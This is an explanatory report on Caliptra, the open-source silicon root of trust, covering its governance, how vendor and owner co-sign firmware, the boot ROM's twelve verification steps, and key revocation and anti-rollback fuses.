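# Caliptra, the open-source root of trust for data-center chips, and how it handles vendor and owner keys

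## What Caliptra is and who signs its firmware

Caliptra is an open-source design for a root of trust, the small part of a chip that checks what runs after it and that nothing else checks. Chip makers can build it into data-center processors, accelerators, network cards and storage controllers. It gives each chip a cryptographic identity, refuses to run Caliptra firmware that lacks the right signatures, and produces signed reports of what the chip has loaded. The vendor, which makes the chip, and the owner, typically a cloud provider that has bought it, both sign that firmware.

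Microsoft, Google, AMD and Nvidia announced Caliptra in 2022 through the Open Compute Project, where data-center operators and their suppliers share hardware designs. The CHIPS Alliance, a Linux Foundation group for open chip designs, now hosts the code.

### The ideas it rests on

Firmware is the low-level software that a chip runs to start itself and manage its circuits, before any operating system loads. It usually sits in rewritable memory so that the maker can fix bugs after the sale, but this also lets anyone with access to that memory replace the firmware. Malicious firmware would survive even if an administrator wiped a compromised operating system.

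The standard defense is a public-key signature. The signer holds two mathematically linked numbers, a private key and a public key. The private key produces a signature over a piece of data, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the data. A chip therefore needs only the public key, and an attacker who extracts it can't use it to make new signatures.

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, and in practice nobody can find two inputs that give the same string. A chip can therefore store a 48-byte hash of a list of large public keys instead of the list itself. When a firmware image arrives with the keys, the chip hashes them and checks that the result matches the stored hash.

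The hash must be stored where an attacker can't rewrite it, so chips keep it in fuses, which are one-time-programmable bits that can change from 0 to 1 but never back. The code that reads the fuses must be permanent too, so it goes into the boot ROM, which is fixed in the silicon at manufacture and runs first when the chip powers on. Not even the vendor can change the ROM afterwards, so a bug in it tends to last as long as the chip.

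The boot ROM, the fuses and some protected circuitry around them make up the root of trust. The ROM verifies the first piece of firmware, which verifies or records the next, and so on up to the operating system. Every later check depends on the root of trust, and nothing else in the chip can verify it. This is the main reason to read its design rather than take the maker's word for it.

Caliptra 2.0 checks both the vendor's and the owner's signatures during a cold boot and during a hitless update. In a cold boot, the machine starts from power-off, the ROM runs and the chain starts over. A hitless update changes the firmware while the machine keeps running. This matters to cloud operators because restarting a server interrupts customers' work or forces the operator to move that work elsewhere.

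### Why cloud companies wanted a shared design

A server holds chips from many makers, and each maker has had its own closed way of securing them. In its October 2022 announcement, the Open Compute Project complained of inconsistent security properties across chips, which server builders had worked around with a separate root of trust on the motherboard. In the Caliptra 2.0 specification, the CHIPS Alliance (2025) warns that a reasonably skilled attacker with access to the board can defeat the detection a separate chip provides, for example by inserting a device on the wires between that chip and the memory it guards. A root of trust inside the processor is much harder to get around.

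Moving it inside, though, puts it in the hands of whoever designs the processor, and a cloud company with ten suppliers then has to understand and operate ten closed designs. Presenters at Hot Chips (2023), an annual chip-design conference, called this variety a "massive drain" on their operations. They also pointed out that customers can see the measurements that these chips report, so the inconsistency reaches customers too. Their answer was a single block that every supplier uses and everybody can inspect. (The name is Spanish for the tip of a root.)

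SemiAnalysis' newsletter article *Caliptra*, based on conversations with engineers at the 2022 summit, reports that Microsoft and Google had each been asking suppliers for their own kind of root of trust. AMD, which received both requests, wanted the two customers to agree on one. SemiAnalysis also expected Microsoft and Google to require Caliptra in the compute, networking and storage-control chips they buy, which would leave suppliers who dislike the design little choice but to adopt it.

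A shared design does carry a risk, since a flaw in it would appear in every vendor's chips at once. On Microsoft's infrastructure blog, Bryankel (2025) argued in *Caliptra 2.1* that a single consistent design attracts concentrated scrutiny and allows focused hardening, and listed independent reviews, formal verification by outside firms and published test results. This scrutiny seems to make a flaw less likely, but one that slipped through would still do wider damage than a flaw in one of ten separate designs.

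### Versions, licensing and control

The Open Compute Project's announcement of Caliptra listed Nvidia and quoted one of its directors, and Mark Russinovich and Bryan Kelly of Microsoft named all four companies in their announcement. SemiAnalysis, however, reported that Nvidia joined after the other three. The first release was version 0.5, a draft specification with initial hardware code. In December 2022 the CHIPS Alliance (2022) announced that the project had joined it.

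| Version | Date | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | October 2022 | Draft specification, first hardware code |
| 1.0 | Specification March 2024 | Identity, measurement, attestation, owner authorization |
| 1.1 | September 2024 | Bug fixes and smaller features |
| 2.0 | Hardware code April 2025, specification July 2025 | The subsystem; ML-DSA signatures, which resist quantum computers |
| 2.1 | Hardware code October 2025 | ML-KEM, a quantum-resistant way to exchange keys; key management for storage drives |

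Microsoft's *Protecting Azure Infrastructure from silicon to systems* gives April as the release date for Caliptra 2.0, while the specification's own revision table gives July. The dates differ because firmware runs a little behind the hardware and the final specification arrives with the firmware, according to the project's plan in CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra @ OCP Global Summit 2024* (2024). Similarly, the CHIPS Alliance (2025) announced the hardware code for 2.1 on October 15, 2025, but a text of the matching specification, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, is labeled "Version 0.1". Work has since moved on to 2.2, which adds USB as a route for loading firmware at boot. The CHIPS Alliance (2026) listed a talk on 2.2 for the Open Compute Project's summit in October 2026.

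The hardware code and the firmware are both under the Apache 2.0 license, so anyone may copy, change and sell them. But according to the project's slides, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, a committee of the four founding companies decides who may use the Caliptra trademark. The committee also settles major technical questions by a three-quarters vote, so any three companies can outvote the fourth if each has one vote. The 2.0 specification asks chip makers to adopt the code without modification. The license doesn't require this, so any pressure to comply would likely come from the trademark and the big buyers' purchasing terms.

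### Passive mode and subsystem mode

Caliptra 2.x offers two ways to build it in, and they differ in how much of the chip Caliptra controls.

Caliptra 1.x supports only passive mode, in which Caliptra sits beside the vendor's own boot controller and the two start together at power-on. The vendor's ROM waits for Caliptra's ROM to signal that it is ready, then passes it the Caliptra firmware. Caliptra's ROM checks the signatures on that firmware, hashes it and starts it. The vendor's code still controls the rest of the chip. Each stage hashes the next one before running it and sends the hash, called a measurement, to Caliptra, which later signs a report of all the measurements it received. Before its own firmware is running, Caliptra has room for only eight measurements. A chip that exceeds eight must turn attestation off until the next cold reset, because the report would be incomplete.

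A passive Caliptra therefore records measurements, and it is up to the vendor's boot code to stop a bad image elsewhere on the chip. For example, Axiado, which makes server-security processors, pairs Caliptra in its control chip with a separate block of its own, the Secure Vault. The Secure Vault handles secure boot, updates and recovery, while Caliptra supplies measurement and identity.

In subsystem mode, Caliptra is the root of trust for the whole chip. This mode adds a second small processor, the Manufacturer Control Unit, to run the vendor's chip-specific firmware, along with a fuse controller and an interface for receiving firmware. At boot, a management controller on the circuit board streams in Caliptra's firmware, and Caliptra's ROM authenticates it. Caliptra then authenticates the SoC manifest, a second signed list that covers the firmware for the rest of the chip, before authorizing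 and starting the control unit's firmware. The control unit fetches any other firmware the chip needs and has Caliptra authorize each piece, since it does no cryptography itself.

If the firmware for another part of the chip lacks authorization, Caliptra can reject it in subsystem mode. In passive mode, the result depends on the vendor's boot code.

Neither version takes much silicon. The CHIPS Alliance's 2.0 specification puts Caliptra at about a quarter of a square millimeter in modern manufacturing processes, compared with several hundred for a large data-center processor. The specification doesn't tie that figure to a particular process or make clear whether it includes the subsystem. *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture* (Kelly, 2025) gives a more detailed count for the full subsystem: 1,640,145 logic gates plus memory, with cryptographic hardware taking up about 62% of the area. The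 control unit and its companion blocks account for roughly 280,000 of those gates, so most of the gates belong to the core that both modes share. At 400 MHz, Caliptra boots and generates its chain of identity certificates in under 200 milliseconds, then mostly idles until something on the chip sends it a request.

### Why both the vendor and the owner sign

The vendor wants to be sure that its chips run only genuine firmware, because its reputation and some of its services depend on this. The vendor must be able to vouch for a particular chip when a customer returns a faulty part or wants proof that a processor will keep data hidden from the cloud company operating it.

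An owner needs to control which genuine firmware its machines run. In a description of its own data-center security, Google (2024) lists the threat of an attacker who installs firmware with known holes in order to break back in. That firmware may still carry a valid vendor signature from its release, so it would pass the vendor's check. Blocking old versions partly addresses this threat. Requiring the owner's signature as well lets the owner decide which releases run on its machines. Kelly, quoted by SemiAnalysis, described the owner's right as ensuring that "only authorized authentic code can run on that device".

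Caliptra gives the vendor's and owner's signatures equal weight. An owner can't load a private build of the Caliptra firmware without the vendor's signature, and a vendor can't force an update onto a customer's fleet, provided the chip has a record of which owner's key to expect. Although several companies write the shared firmware, each vendor signs it for its own chips with its own keys. The firmware manifest carries both the vendor's and the owner's signatures.

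A Caliptra owner can't keep the firmware current alone, because each fix has to wait for the vendor's signature. OpenTitan, a related open-source root of trust that Google has developed with partners, mostly as a separate chip, takes a different approach, although some of its circuit blocks are being adopted in Caliptra. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) presents ownership transfer as a way to "move away from co-signing", leaving the owner in full control of its update schedule. Depending on the vendor is easier to accept with Caliptra, which is a block inside the vendor's own processor, because the vendor is responsible for how the whole chip behaves.

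### Who has built it in

Caliptra's founders have made the firmest commitments to using it. The 2.0 specification calls Caliptra a "committed intercept" for AMD's server chips and for the chips that Google and Microsoft design for their own clouds. This industry term means that a feature is scheduled for a coming product, so it doesn't establish that any chip with Caliptra has shipped. *Chip Giants Finalize Specs Baking Security Into Silicon* (Shah, 2024) reported that the first chips would reach the market in 2026 and that Google was working with its suppliers to add Caliptra to their processors, graphics chips and storage drives.

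By October 2024 the CHIPS Alliance had congratulated AMD, ASPEED (which makes server management chips) and Axiado on integrating Caliptra 1.x into their products, though Axiado describes Caliptra 1.0 as an option in its control chips. A year later, Bryankel wrote of "broad adoption" but named no products. In Kelly's slides on Azure, the line about deployment in all new servers in 2025 refers to Microsoft's separate key-storage chip, not to Caliptra.

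Interest in Caliptra has widened in 2026. In 2024, Shah named Intel as the big company missing from the project. This October, an Intel speaker took part in a Caliptra-related panel at the summit, where other sessions included people from Marvell and the four founders.

There is less evidence for AI accelerators. Google comes closest to a direct statement in its 2024 security document, which describes Caliptra as building trust in the firmware on chips "such as CPUs, GPUs, and TPUs". TPUs are Google's own AI accelerators, but the document doesn't specify a generation. When the project launched, Nvidia spoke of working with Caliptra on security for confidential computing but named no product.

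AMD's recent accelerators have features that resemble Caliptra's. AMD's brochure for the MI350 series advertises secure boot and an identity built on DICE, the standard that Caliptra also uses to derive a chip's keys. AMD (2026) again promoted secure boot for the newer MI400 series. Its white paper on the MI455X, the MI400 model built for rack-scale systems, describes a "silicon root of trust" that supports SPDM, a standard protocol for querying a device's identity and firmware. These features are consistent with either Caliptra or a proprietary block. None of these statements identifies an AI accelerator now on sale as containing Caliptra, so its presence in any particular model remains unconfirmed.

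## How the chip checks a firmware image

Caliptra's firmware arrives as a single file containing nearly everything the boot ROM needs to check it. The chip itself supplies only a few short values: one hash each for the vendor's and owner's keys, a record of revoked keys, and a minimum version number. The ROM first checks the keys in the file against these values. It then uses the keys to check the signatures, and the signed hashes to check the code.

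### What the file contains

The firmware image starts with a manifest, which contains a preamble, a header and a table of contents. Two programs follow the manifest, First Mutable Code and the runtime firmware. The ROM starts First Mutable Code, a small program that the vendor can change after manufacture, unlike the ROM. First Mutable Code then starts the runtime firmware, which stays running and provides Caliptra's services to the rest of the chip.

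The sizes below add up the fields that the CHIPS Alliance lists in the 2.0 specification.

| Part | Size | Contents | How the ROM checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preamble | 16,588 bytes | Vendor key descriptors, the public keys in use, all the signatures | Compares the keys with values stored on the chip |
| Header | 156 bytes | Hash of the table of contents, vendor slot numbers, vendor data, owner data | Verifies the vendor's and owner's signatures |
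| Table of contents | 208 bytes | Size, memory address, version and hash of each program | Compares its hash with the one in the header |
| First Mutable Code | Varies | Program code | Compares its hash with the one in the table of contents |
| Runtime firmware | Varies | Program code | Compares its hash with the one in the table of contents |

The vendor and the owner each sign only the 156-byte header. The header contains the hash of the table of contents, which contains the hashes of both programs, so a signature on the header protects all the code. This arrangement is meant to reduce the number of signatures that the ROM has to verify during boot, according to the CHIPS Alliance's ROM specification for 2.1.

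The preamble is unsigned because it holds the signatures, which can't cover themselves, and the public keys, which the ROM needs before it can verify anything. It is large because in 2.x the vendor and the owner each sign the header twice, once with ECDSA, a conventional elliptic-curve scheme, and once with a quantum-resistant scheme, either ML-DSA or LMS. Both signatures from each party must be valid.

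The Caliptra 2.1 documents differ on some fields of the firmware image. The draft main specification moves the security version number (SVN) from the table of contents into the header and adds descriptors for the owner's keys, while the ROM specification keeps the 2.0 layout. These differences don't affect the logic of the checks, but the source code is probably the better reference for anyone writing a tool to read the images.

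### One fused hash for all the vendor's keys

A vendor needs more than one signing key, because a key may leak or wear out during the chip's life. Caliptra 2.x gives the vendor four slots for ECDSA keys, plus either four slots for ML-DSA keys or 32 for LMS keys. Storing eight full ECDSA and ML-DSA public keys on the chip would take 86,016 fuses, but Caliptra uses 384.

It does this with two levels of hashing:

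- The vendor hashes each public key and writes the 48-byte results into two key descriptors, one for the ECDSA keys and one for the quantum-resistant keys. Each position in a descriptor is a key slot.
- The vendor then hashes the two descriptors together and burns this single 384-bit result into the chip's fuses at manufacture.

Every firmware image includes both descriptors but only the two vendor keys it uses, one ECDSA key and one quantum-resistant key. The ROM can use the fuses to verify the descriptors and the descriptors to verify the keys.

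Caliptra 1.x saved just as many fuses without the extra level of hashes. According to the CHIPS Alliance's ROM specification for 1.0, the preamble carried all four ECDSA keys and all 32 LMS keys, and the fuses held one hash of the whole set. The extra level in 2.x makes the image smaller. An ML-DSA public key takes 2,592 bytes, so eight full vendor keys would add 10,752 bytes to every image, while the descriptors and the two active keys take 4,424. An LMS public key is only 48 bytes, the same as its hash, so descriptors would have saved almost no space in 1.x.

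A single hash covers the whole set of vendor keys, so the vendor has to generate every key in the set before burning the hash into fuses. Afterwards it can only remove keys, by setting revocation fuses. Adding a key to an empty slot later would change the descriptor and therefore its hash. About half of the 384 bits would differ, and about half of those would have to go from 1 back to 0, which a fuse can't do. The vendor could try candidate keys until one produced a hash that needed only changes from 0 to 1, but each attempt would have about a one in 2<sup>192</sup> chance of success.

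### The twelve steps

The CHIPS Alliance lists the same twelve steps in the 2.0 specification and the 2.1 draft. If any check fails at a cold boot, the ROM writes an error code to a register that the rest of the chip can read, and it doesn't start the firmware. In subsystem mode it also reports a failed recovery and a fatal error through the interface that delivered the image. The chip then has to reset Caliptra and supply a good image.

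1. The ROM hashes the vendor key descriptors in the preamble and compares the result with the vendor hash in the fuses. A mismatch means that the image lists a different set of vendor keys from the one the vendor fixed at manufacture.
2. The preamble names one ECDSA slot and one quantum-resistant slot and includes the public key for each. The ROM hashes these keys and compares the results with the descriptor entries for those slots. This catches both a substituted key and a wrong slot number.
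3. The ROM hashes the owner's public keys in the preamble and compares the result with the owner key hash that the chip holds. A mismatch means that somebody prepared the image for a different owner.
4. The ROM looks up the vendor's slot numbers in the revocation masks, the fuses that record disabled keys. If the vendor has revoked either slot, the image fails even if its signatures are mathematically valid.
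5. The ROM hashes the header from its first byte to the end of the vendor data field. The result is the vendor digest ("digest" is another word for the output of a hash function). This step is only a calculation, so there is no comparison to fail.
6. The ROM repeats the calculation, but continues to the end of the owner data field, which gives the owner digest.
7. The ROM verifies the vendor's signatures, using the vendor digest and the vendor keys from the preamble. A failure means that the holder of the vendor's private keys didn't sign this header.
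8. The ROM verifies the owner's signatures in the same way, with the owner digest and the owner's keys.
9. The ROM hashes the table of contents and compares the result with the hash in the header. Both parties have signed the header, so a mismatch means that the table has changed since they signed.
10. The ROM hashes First Mutable Code and compares the result with its entry in the table of contents.
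11. The ROM does the same for the runtime firmware.
12. The ROM compares the SVN in the image with the minimum in the fuses and rejects an image that falls below it.

The ROM specification for 2.1 places the version check right after the table of contents check instead of last. The order matters little because the ROM starts First Mutable Code only after the whole image has passed.

The preamble can safely be unsigned. An attacker can change anything in it, but the ROM compares the descriptors with the fuses, the vendor keys with the descriptors, and the owner keys with the owner key hash. The signatures in the preamble are useful only if they match the header.

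### When the ROM skips a check

The 2.0 specification allows three exceptions, the broadest of which is for blank chips. If a chip's fuses haven't been programmed yet (the "unprovisioned" state), its ROM skips the version check and continues even when the descriptors don't match the vendor hash. The image still needs valid signatures, but anyone can produce them by supplying both the keys and the descriptors.

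Engineers need the unprovisioned state to run test firmware on early chips. Caliptra treats this state as insecure and clears its secrets. The certificate for First Mutable Code also marks the chip as not configured, so a remote party can tell it from a finished chip. However, Caliptra gets its state from the surrounding chip. If a vendor's design could put a finished chip back into the unprovisioned state, the owner would lose the protection of the vendor's fused hash.

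The next exception applies when the chip has no owner key hash, meaning the value is all zeros. The ROM then skips the comparison in step 3. It still verifies the owner's signatures, but with whatever owner keys the image contains, so the check proves only that whoever added those keys also holds the matching private keys. A vendor could generate a new owner key, sign with it and boot the chip without the owner's involvement.

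Caliptra limits the damage from an unfamiliar owner key in two ways, though neither prevents the first boot with that key. The ROM keeps the hash of the owner keys it accepted at cold boot and refuses any hitless update that uses different ones. Caliptra also includes this hash in its attestation, with a flag showing whether the chip held an owner key hash, so an owner who checks the attestation can spot an unfamiliar key.

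A vendor can also permanently disable the version check by burning one fuse. The specification provides this option for platforms that block old firmware by other means, such as a separate root of trust on the motherboard.

The exemptions from the version check go back to 1.x. They appear in ROM code that Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues (2023) reproduced in *Caliptra Security Assessment*, an audit that Microsoft commissioned from the security firm NCC Group. The auditors also found a high-risk flaw in how the 1.x ROM verified images, and confirmed in October 2023 that the developers had fixed it.

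The project also publishes a "Fake ROM" for testing designs before the silicon exists. By default, it doesn't verify firmware images. It is a separate build, so it affects a finished chip only if the vendor puts it into the silicon instead of the real ROM.

### What each signature covers

The vendor's signatures cover the first 116 bytes of the header, and the owner's cover all 156. The difference is the owner data, a 40-byte field at the end of the header that follows a vendor data field of the same size. Each field holds a start date and an end date for the certificates that Caliptra issues for its own firmware, and the owner's dates take precedence.

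This lets the vendor sign a release once and send the same file to every customer. Each owner then fills in its own dates, adds its public keys and signs. None of that touches the bytes that the vendor signed. (The ROM specification for 2.1 describes one hash of the header for both parties. The main specification's account, with two digests, seems more likely to be right, since with a single hash the vendor would have to sign separately for every customer's dates.)

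The layout lets an owner change keys without the vendor's help. The owner takes the release it already has, replaces its old keys and signatures in the preamble, and signs the same header again. The chip must also hold the new owner key hash. A vendor that moves to a new key slot needs the owner to sign again. The slot numbers are in the part of the header that both parties sign, so changing them invalidates the owner's signatures.

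Once a chip holds an owner key hash, the twelve steps stop either party from producing a bootable image alone:

- If the vendor signs new firmware and puts in owner keys of its own, their hash doesn't match the owner key hash and step 3 fails.
- If the owner signs its own build and puts in vendor keys of its own, step 2 fails, and if it also rewrites the descriptors, step 1 fails.

Every release, however small the change, needs new signatures from both the vendor and the owner. Even a one-line fix to the runtime firmware changes its hash, which changes the table of contents and then the header.

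The rule lets each party veto only new firmware. An image that both have signed keeps passing the signature checks as long as its keys remain valid. An owner who regrets approving a release can't stop the chip from booting it by refusing to sign the next one. The version check and the revocation masks exist to block such a release.

### Checks during a hitless update

During a hitless update, the ROM runs the same verification, then checks that the vendor's slot numbers, the owner key hash and the hash of First Mutable Code match the values it saved at the last cold boot. A hitless update can therefore replace only the runtime firmware. Changing the vendor slot, the owner key or First Mutable Code requires a cold boot, so a cloud operator that wants to change keys across its fleet has to restart its machines, or at least power-cycle the chips.

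A failed update is much less disruptive than a failed boot. According to the 2.1 ROM specification, the ROM records a non-fatal error, leaves the new runtime firmware in the buffer where it arrived, and restarts the existing firmware.

The ROM doesn't verify the firmware again after a warm reset, which restarts Caliptra without cutting its power. The code that passed the earlier checks is still in Caliptra's own memory, and the ROM reuses it.

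### A worked example

In this example, which has invented numbers, a finished chip uses Caliptra 2.0 with ECDSA and ML-DSA keys and has an owner key hash. The vendor has revoked slot 0 for both schemes, so each four-bit revocation mask is 0001, with slot 0 on the right. The minimum SVN in the fuses is 3. A new image has SVN 4 and is signed with the vendor's slot 1 keys and the owner's keys.

Suppose someone intercepts a copy of that image and changes one byte in the runtime firmware. The table shows what happens to the original and altered images during a cold boot.

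| Step | What the ROM does | Original image | Altered image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compares the hash of the descriptors with the vendor hash in the fuses | Match | Match |
| 2 | Compares the hashes of the two vendor keys with the slot 1 entries | Match | Match |
| 3 | Compares the hash of the owner's keys with the owner key hash | Match | Match |
| 4 | Reads bit 1 of each revocation mask | 0, so the keys are usable | 0, so the keys are usable |
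| 5 | Hashes the first 116 bytes of the header | Vendor digest | Same digest |
| 6 | Hashes all 156 bytes of the header | Owner digest | Same digest |
| 7 | Verifies the vendor's ECDSA and ML-DSA signatures | Valid | Valid |
| 8 | Verifies the owner's ECDSA and ML-DSA signatures | Valid | Valid |
| 9 | Compares the hash of the table of contents with the header | Match | Match |
| 10 | Compares the hash of First Mutable Code with the table of contents | Match | Match |
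| 11 | Compares the hash of the runtime firmware with the table of contents | Match | Mismatch: the ROM rejects the image |
| 12 | Compares the image's SVN with the minimum | 4 is at least 3, so the image boots | Not reached |

If an attacker changes one byte of the runtime firmware and leaves the header alone, the image's four signatures are still valid. The image fails because the runtime firmware's hash no longer matches the one in the table of contents. First Mutable Code is intact and passes its own check, but the ROM doesn't start it, so nothing from the altered file runs. If the same file arrived as a hitless update, the chip would keep its existing firmware.

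The attacker could try to repair the file by putting the new hash of the runtime firmware into the table of contents. Step 11 then passes, but the table has changed, so step 9 fails. Correcting the table's hash in the header fixes that, but the signatures no longer match the header, so step 7 fails. The attacker could then sign the new header with their own key and put that key in the preamble as the vendor's, but its hash isn't in slot 1, so step 2 fails. Writing the hash into slot 1 changes the descriptor, so step 1, which checks the descriptor against the fuses, fails. The attacker can't change the fuses by editing a file.

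An attacker who had stolen the vendor's slot 1 private keys could sign altered firmware that would pass step 7, but it would fail step 8 without the owner's signatures. If the attacker swapped in a different owner key, the image would fail at step 3 instead. On a chip with no owner key hash, the swap would work and the altered firmware would boot.

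## Revoking vendor keys and blocking old firmware

If a vendor's private key is stolen or an old firmware release has a known vulnerability, the vendor has to change what the chip accepts. Caliptra uses revocation masks to disable individual vendor keys and a minimum security version number (SVN) to block old releases. Both use fuses, so the vendor can't reverse either one.

### One fuse bit per key

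Caliptra 2.x has three revocation masks, with four bits for the ECDSA slots, 32 for the LMS slots and four for the ML-DSA slots. Burning bit *n* disables only the key in slot *n*. For example, an ECDSA mask of 0101, with slot 0 on the right, means that slots 0 and 2 are revoked and slots 1 and 3 still work. A separate pair of fuse bits selects LMS or ML-DSA for the chip, so only the ECDSA mask and the mask for the selected algorithm matter.

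LMS gets more slots because each LMS key can safely sign only a limited number of times. With the settings Caliptra uses, the limit is 2<sup>15</sup>, or 32,768, signatures per key, which gives about a million across all 32 keys. A vendor may therefore have to move to a new LMS key even if nobody steals the old one.

Every image needs valid signatures under both ECDSA and ML-DSA, so a thief who has only the vendor's ECDSA key can't forge an image. The vendor can also replace just that key, for instance by pairing ECDSA slot 1 with ML-DSA slot 0. But a chip needs a usable key for each scheme, so one with no usable ECDSA key would reject every image even if all four ML-DSA keys were still usable.

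Spare keys help only if a thief doesn't get them too. In the 2.0 specification, the CHIPS Alliance recommends that vendors create their LMS keys in several hardware security modules (tamper-resistant devices for holding private keys) in different parts of the world. The same precaution makes sense for the four ECDSA keys. The vendor fixes them at manufacture, so if a thief copies all four private keys, the vendor has no safe key to switch to.

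### What happens at the last slot

Under the CHIPS Alliance's ROM specification for 2.1, validation fails if the mask disables the key that an image uses, with no exception listed for the last slot. CHIPS Alliance's *Integrator's Guide*, which covers subsystem mode, likewise treats a mask of 1111 for a key type as full revocation of that type. On this reading, a chip with all four ECDSA bits burned would never boot Caliptra firmware again.

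That conclusion needs checking against the ROM's verification code, which could treat the last slot as a special case. Chip makers disagree about whether it should be one:

- Nvidia's *PKC Key Revocation* describes 16 keys on the Jetson Thor, a processor for robots and other embedded devices. The owner can revoke the first 15 but not the last.
- Nvidia's *Revoke a Fused PKC Key* gives the reason for the same rule on its IGX platform: the system can always boot with an image signed by the last key.
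- AMD's *Key Revocation* (2020) takes the opposite approach for its Versal chips. They hold hashes of three primary keys, and revoking the third leaves the device unable to boot.

If Caliptra's ROM enforces revocation of the last slot, a vendor could use the mask to retire a chip permanently, and so could anyone else who found a way to burn those fuses. If the ROM ignores that bit, the chip can't be disabled this way, but the last key can't be revoked either. Anyone who stole that key could sign vendor firmware for the life of the chip, and only the need for the owner's signature would prevent the chip from running it.

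The vendor can replace its ECDSA key three times on a chip with one set of keys. The private key for the last slot needs the most protection because no key can replace it, so it should probably stay offline until the third revocation. Unlike Caliptra, AMD's Versal chips have a second tier of signing keys, which the vendor can revoke 255 times without revoking any of the three primary keys.

### Sixteen sets of keys in subsystem mode

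A passive Caliptra has a single vendor hash, which covers one set of vendor keys. Subsystem mode has room for 16 vendor hashes, according to the fuse map for version 2.1.1 in CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide*. This report calls these 16 positions hash slots to distinguish them from the key slots inside a descriptor. Each hash slot has its own revocation masks and its own choice between LMS and ML-DSA. A vendor that fills all 16 has 64 ECDSA keys.

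Caliptra's own ROM still checks an image against just one hash. The ROM of the Manufacturer Control Unit, the second processor in subsystem mode, picks the hash slot before that check begins:

1. It skips any hash slot that the vendor has marked invalid. The fuse field for this has the confusing name VENDOR_PK_HASH_VALID, in which a 1 means invalid.
2. It skips any hash slot that doesn't have at least one unrevoked ECDSA key and one unrevoked quantum-resistant key.
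3. It takes the first hash slot left, counting up from 0.

If the board sets a hardware pin, the ROM skips the first usable hash slot and uses the second. This lets an operator try firmware signed under a new set of keys without burning any fuses. If the new firmware fails, the operator releases the pin and returns to the old image.

The pin doesn't protect against someone who has stolen a key, though, because anyone who controls the pin can choose either hash slot while both are usable. The vendor still has to disable the compromised slot. The published rule also doesn't check for an empty slot. If the vendor had filled only one, setting the pin would apparently select a blank hash, which no image could match.

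The CHIPS Alliance describes two ways to move to a new key. If the new key belongs to the same hash slot, the owner loads firmware signed with the next key, and that firmware burns the revocation bit for the old key once it is running. If the vendor has to abandon the whole hash slot, the procedure is longer:

1. The operator loads firmware signed with a key from the next hash slot.
2. The operator sets the pin and restarts the chip.
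3. The control unit's ROM skips the old hash slot and selects the new one.
4. The new firmware starts and marks the old hash slot invalid.
5. The operator releases the pin.

The guide doesn't list the last step, but it follows from the selection rule. Once the old hash slot is invalid, the new one is the first usable slot, and the ROM would skip it too if the pin were still set.

In both procedures, the chip boots with the new key before it revokes the old one, so a faulty image doesn't leave it unable to boot. According to the guide, the firmware that burns these fuses is still in development. A chip maker can replace the selection rule with its own, so outsiders can't assume that a particular chip follows this one.

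The extra hash slots loosen the rule that, after manufacture, a vendor can remove keys but not add them. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU) Firmware and SDK*, the control unit's ROM normally locks the selected hash slot and all higher ones against writing. A different pin setting makes the ROM skip the lock, so later firmware can write hashes of new key sets into empty slots. For now, the running firmware can also change the lock, so the design relies on this firmware not to corrupt the hashes.

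The fuse controller can permanently close a group of fuses to further burning, and hash slots 1 to 15 share a group with the marks that invalidate them. A vendor that closed this group at the factory could not later add key sets or mark a hash slot invalid. It could still disable a hash slot by burning the revocation masks, which are in a different group.

In the 2.1.1 fuse map, each hash slot takes 48 bytes for the hash, four for the choice of scheme and 12 for the three masks. The 16 slots and the field that marks invalid ones take 1,040 bytes, or 8,320 fuses. The passive design needs 426 fuses for the same purposes.

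Fuses occasionally fail to burn or give a wrong reading, so the chip needs extra fuses for redundancy. It can protect a hash with an error-correcting code because the vendor writes the hash only once. This doesn't suit the masks, which gain bits over the years, because each new bit would require a new code in fuses that the chip has already burned. CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification* recommends a simpler method for version fuses, which have the same problem. The chip burns three fuses for every bit and reads a 1 if any of them is a 1. This works better than a majority vote because fuses get stuck at 0 far more often than they flip to 1.

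With this method, the four ECDSA mask bits would need 12 fuses, which fit in the 32 that the map reserves. The 32 LMS mask bits would need 96, too many to fit. The documents also give different sizes for the LMS masks, 16 bits per hash slot in the *Integrator's Guide* and 32 in the ROM specification.

### When a burned fuse takes effect

During a cold boot, the chip copies the fuse values into registers that Caliptra's ROM reads, then locks those registers. According to the 2.0 specification, the lock lasts through a warm reset. If firmware burns a revocation bit on a running machine, Caliptra therefore continues to use the old revocation mask until the next cold boot, which requires cutting the power.

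Hitless updates are also tied to the vendor slots of the last cold boot, so the effect of burning the bit for slot 0 depends on how the chip last started:

- **On slot 0 firmware:** The burn changes nothing yet. The ROM still accepts hitless updates signed with slot 0 and refuses those signed with slot 1.
- **On slot 1 firmware:** The ROM already refuses hitless updates signed with slot 0. Before the burn, an attacker could still get a slot 0 image accepted at a cold boot. The burn closes that route too, because the next cold boot loads the new mask.

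It is better to restart each machine before burning the fuse that revokes the old key. The operator then needs only one restart, and the old key is useless as soon as the burn finishes.

### Minimum versions

The chip keeps its minimum SVN in a 128-bit fuse field. Each increase of one burns one more bit, so the minimum can't go above 128. An ordinary binary number wouldn't work because going from 3 (011) to 4 (100) would mean turning two fuses back to 0, and burned fuses can't be reset.

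An image whose SVN equals the minimum passes the ROM's check. Version 1.x had a second, 32-bit field for First Mutable Code, but 2.0 retires it and uses one SVN for all of Caliptra's firmware. The firmware for the rest of the chip has its own version fuses.

The SVN is separate from the release number. A vendor can give the same SVN to a series of releases and raise it only when a release fixes a security hole, so an owner can still go back to an earlier release with the same SVN. The CHIPS Alliance expects vendors to use the feature sparingly, but 128 steps would allow an increase every 20 days for seven years. A chip that reaches the maximum SVN keeps enforcing it as the minimum but can't raise it further.

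In subsystem mode, the control unit's ROM burns the version fuses. A CHIPS Alliance document distinguishes a release's security version number (SVN) from the minimum SVN that the release sets for the chip to enforce. A release could have SVN 10 and a minimum of 7, for example, so that the operator could still go back to 7, 8 or 9. For Caliptra's own firmware, however, the same document sets the minimum to the release's SVN. The first cold boot of a release with SVN 4 would then block every release with SVN 3, even if the new one turned out to be faulty. The distinction seems to help only with firmware for other parts of the chip.

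The ROM burns the version fuses, so an attacker who takes over the running firmware can't raise the minimum version to 128 and lock out the vendor's genuine releases. Revocation lacks this protection in the reference design, because the running firmware burns the revocation bits. A power failure during a version burn does no harm, since it can't lower the count and the next boot finishes the burn.

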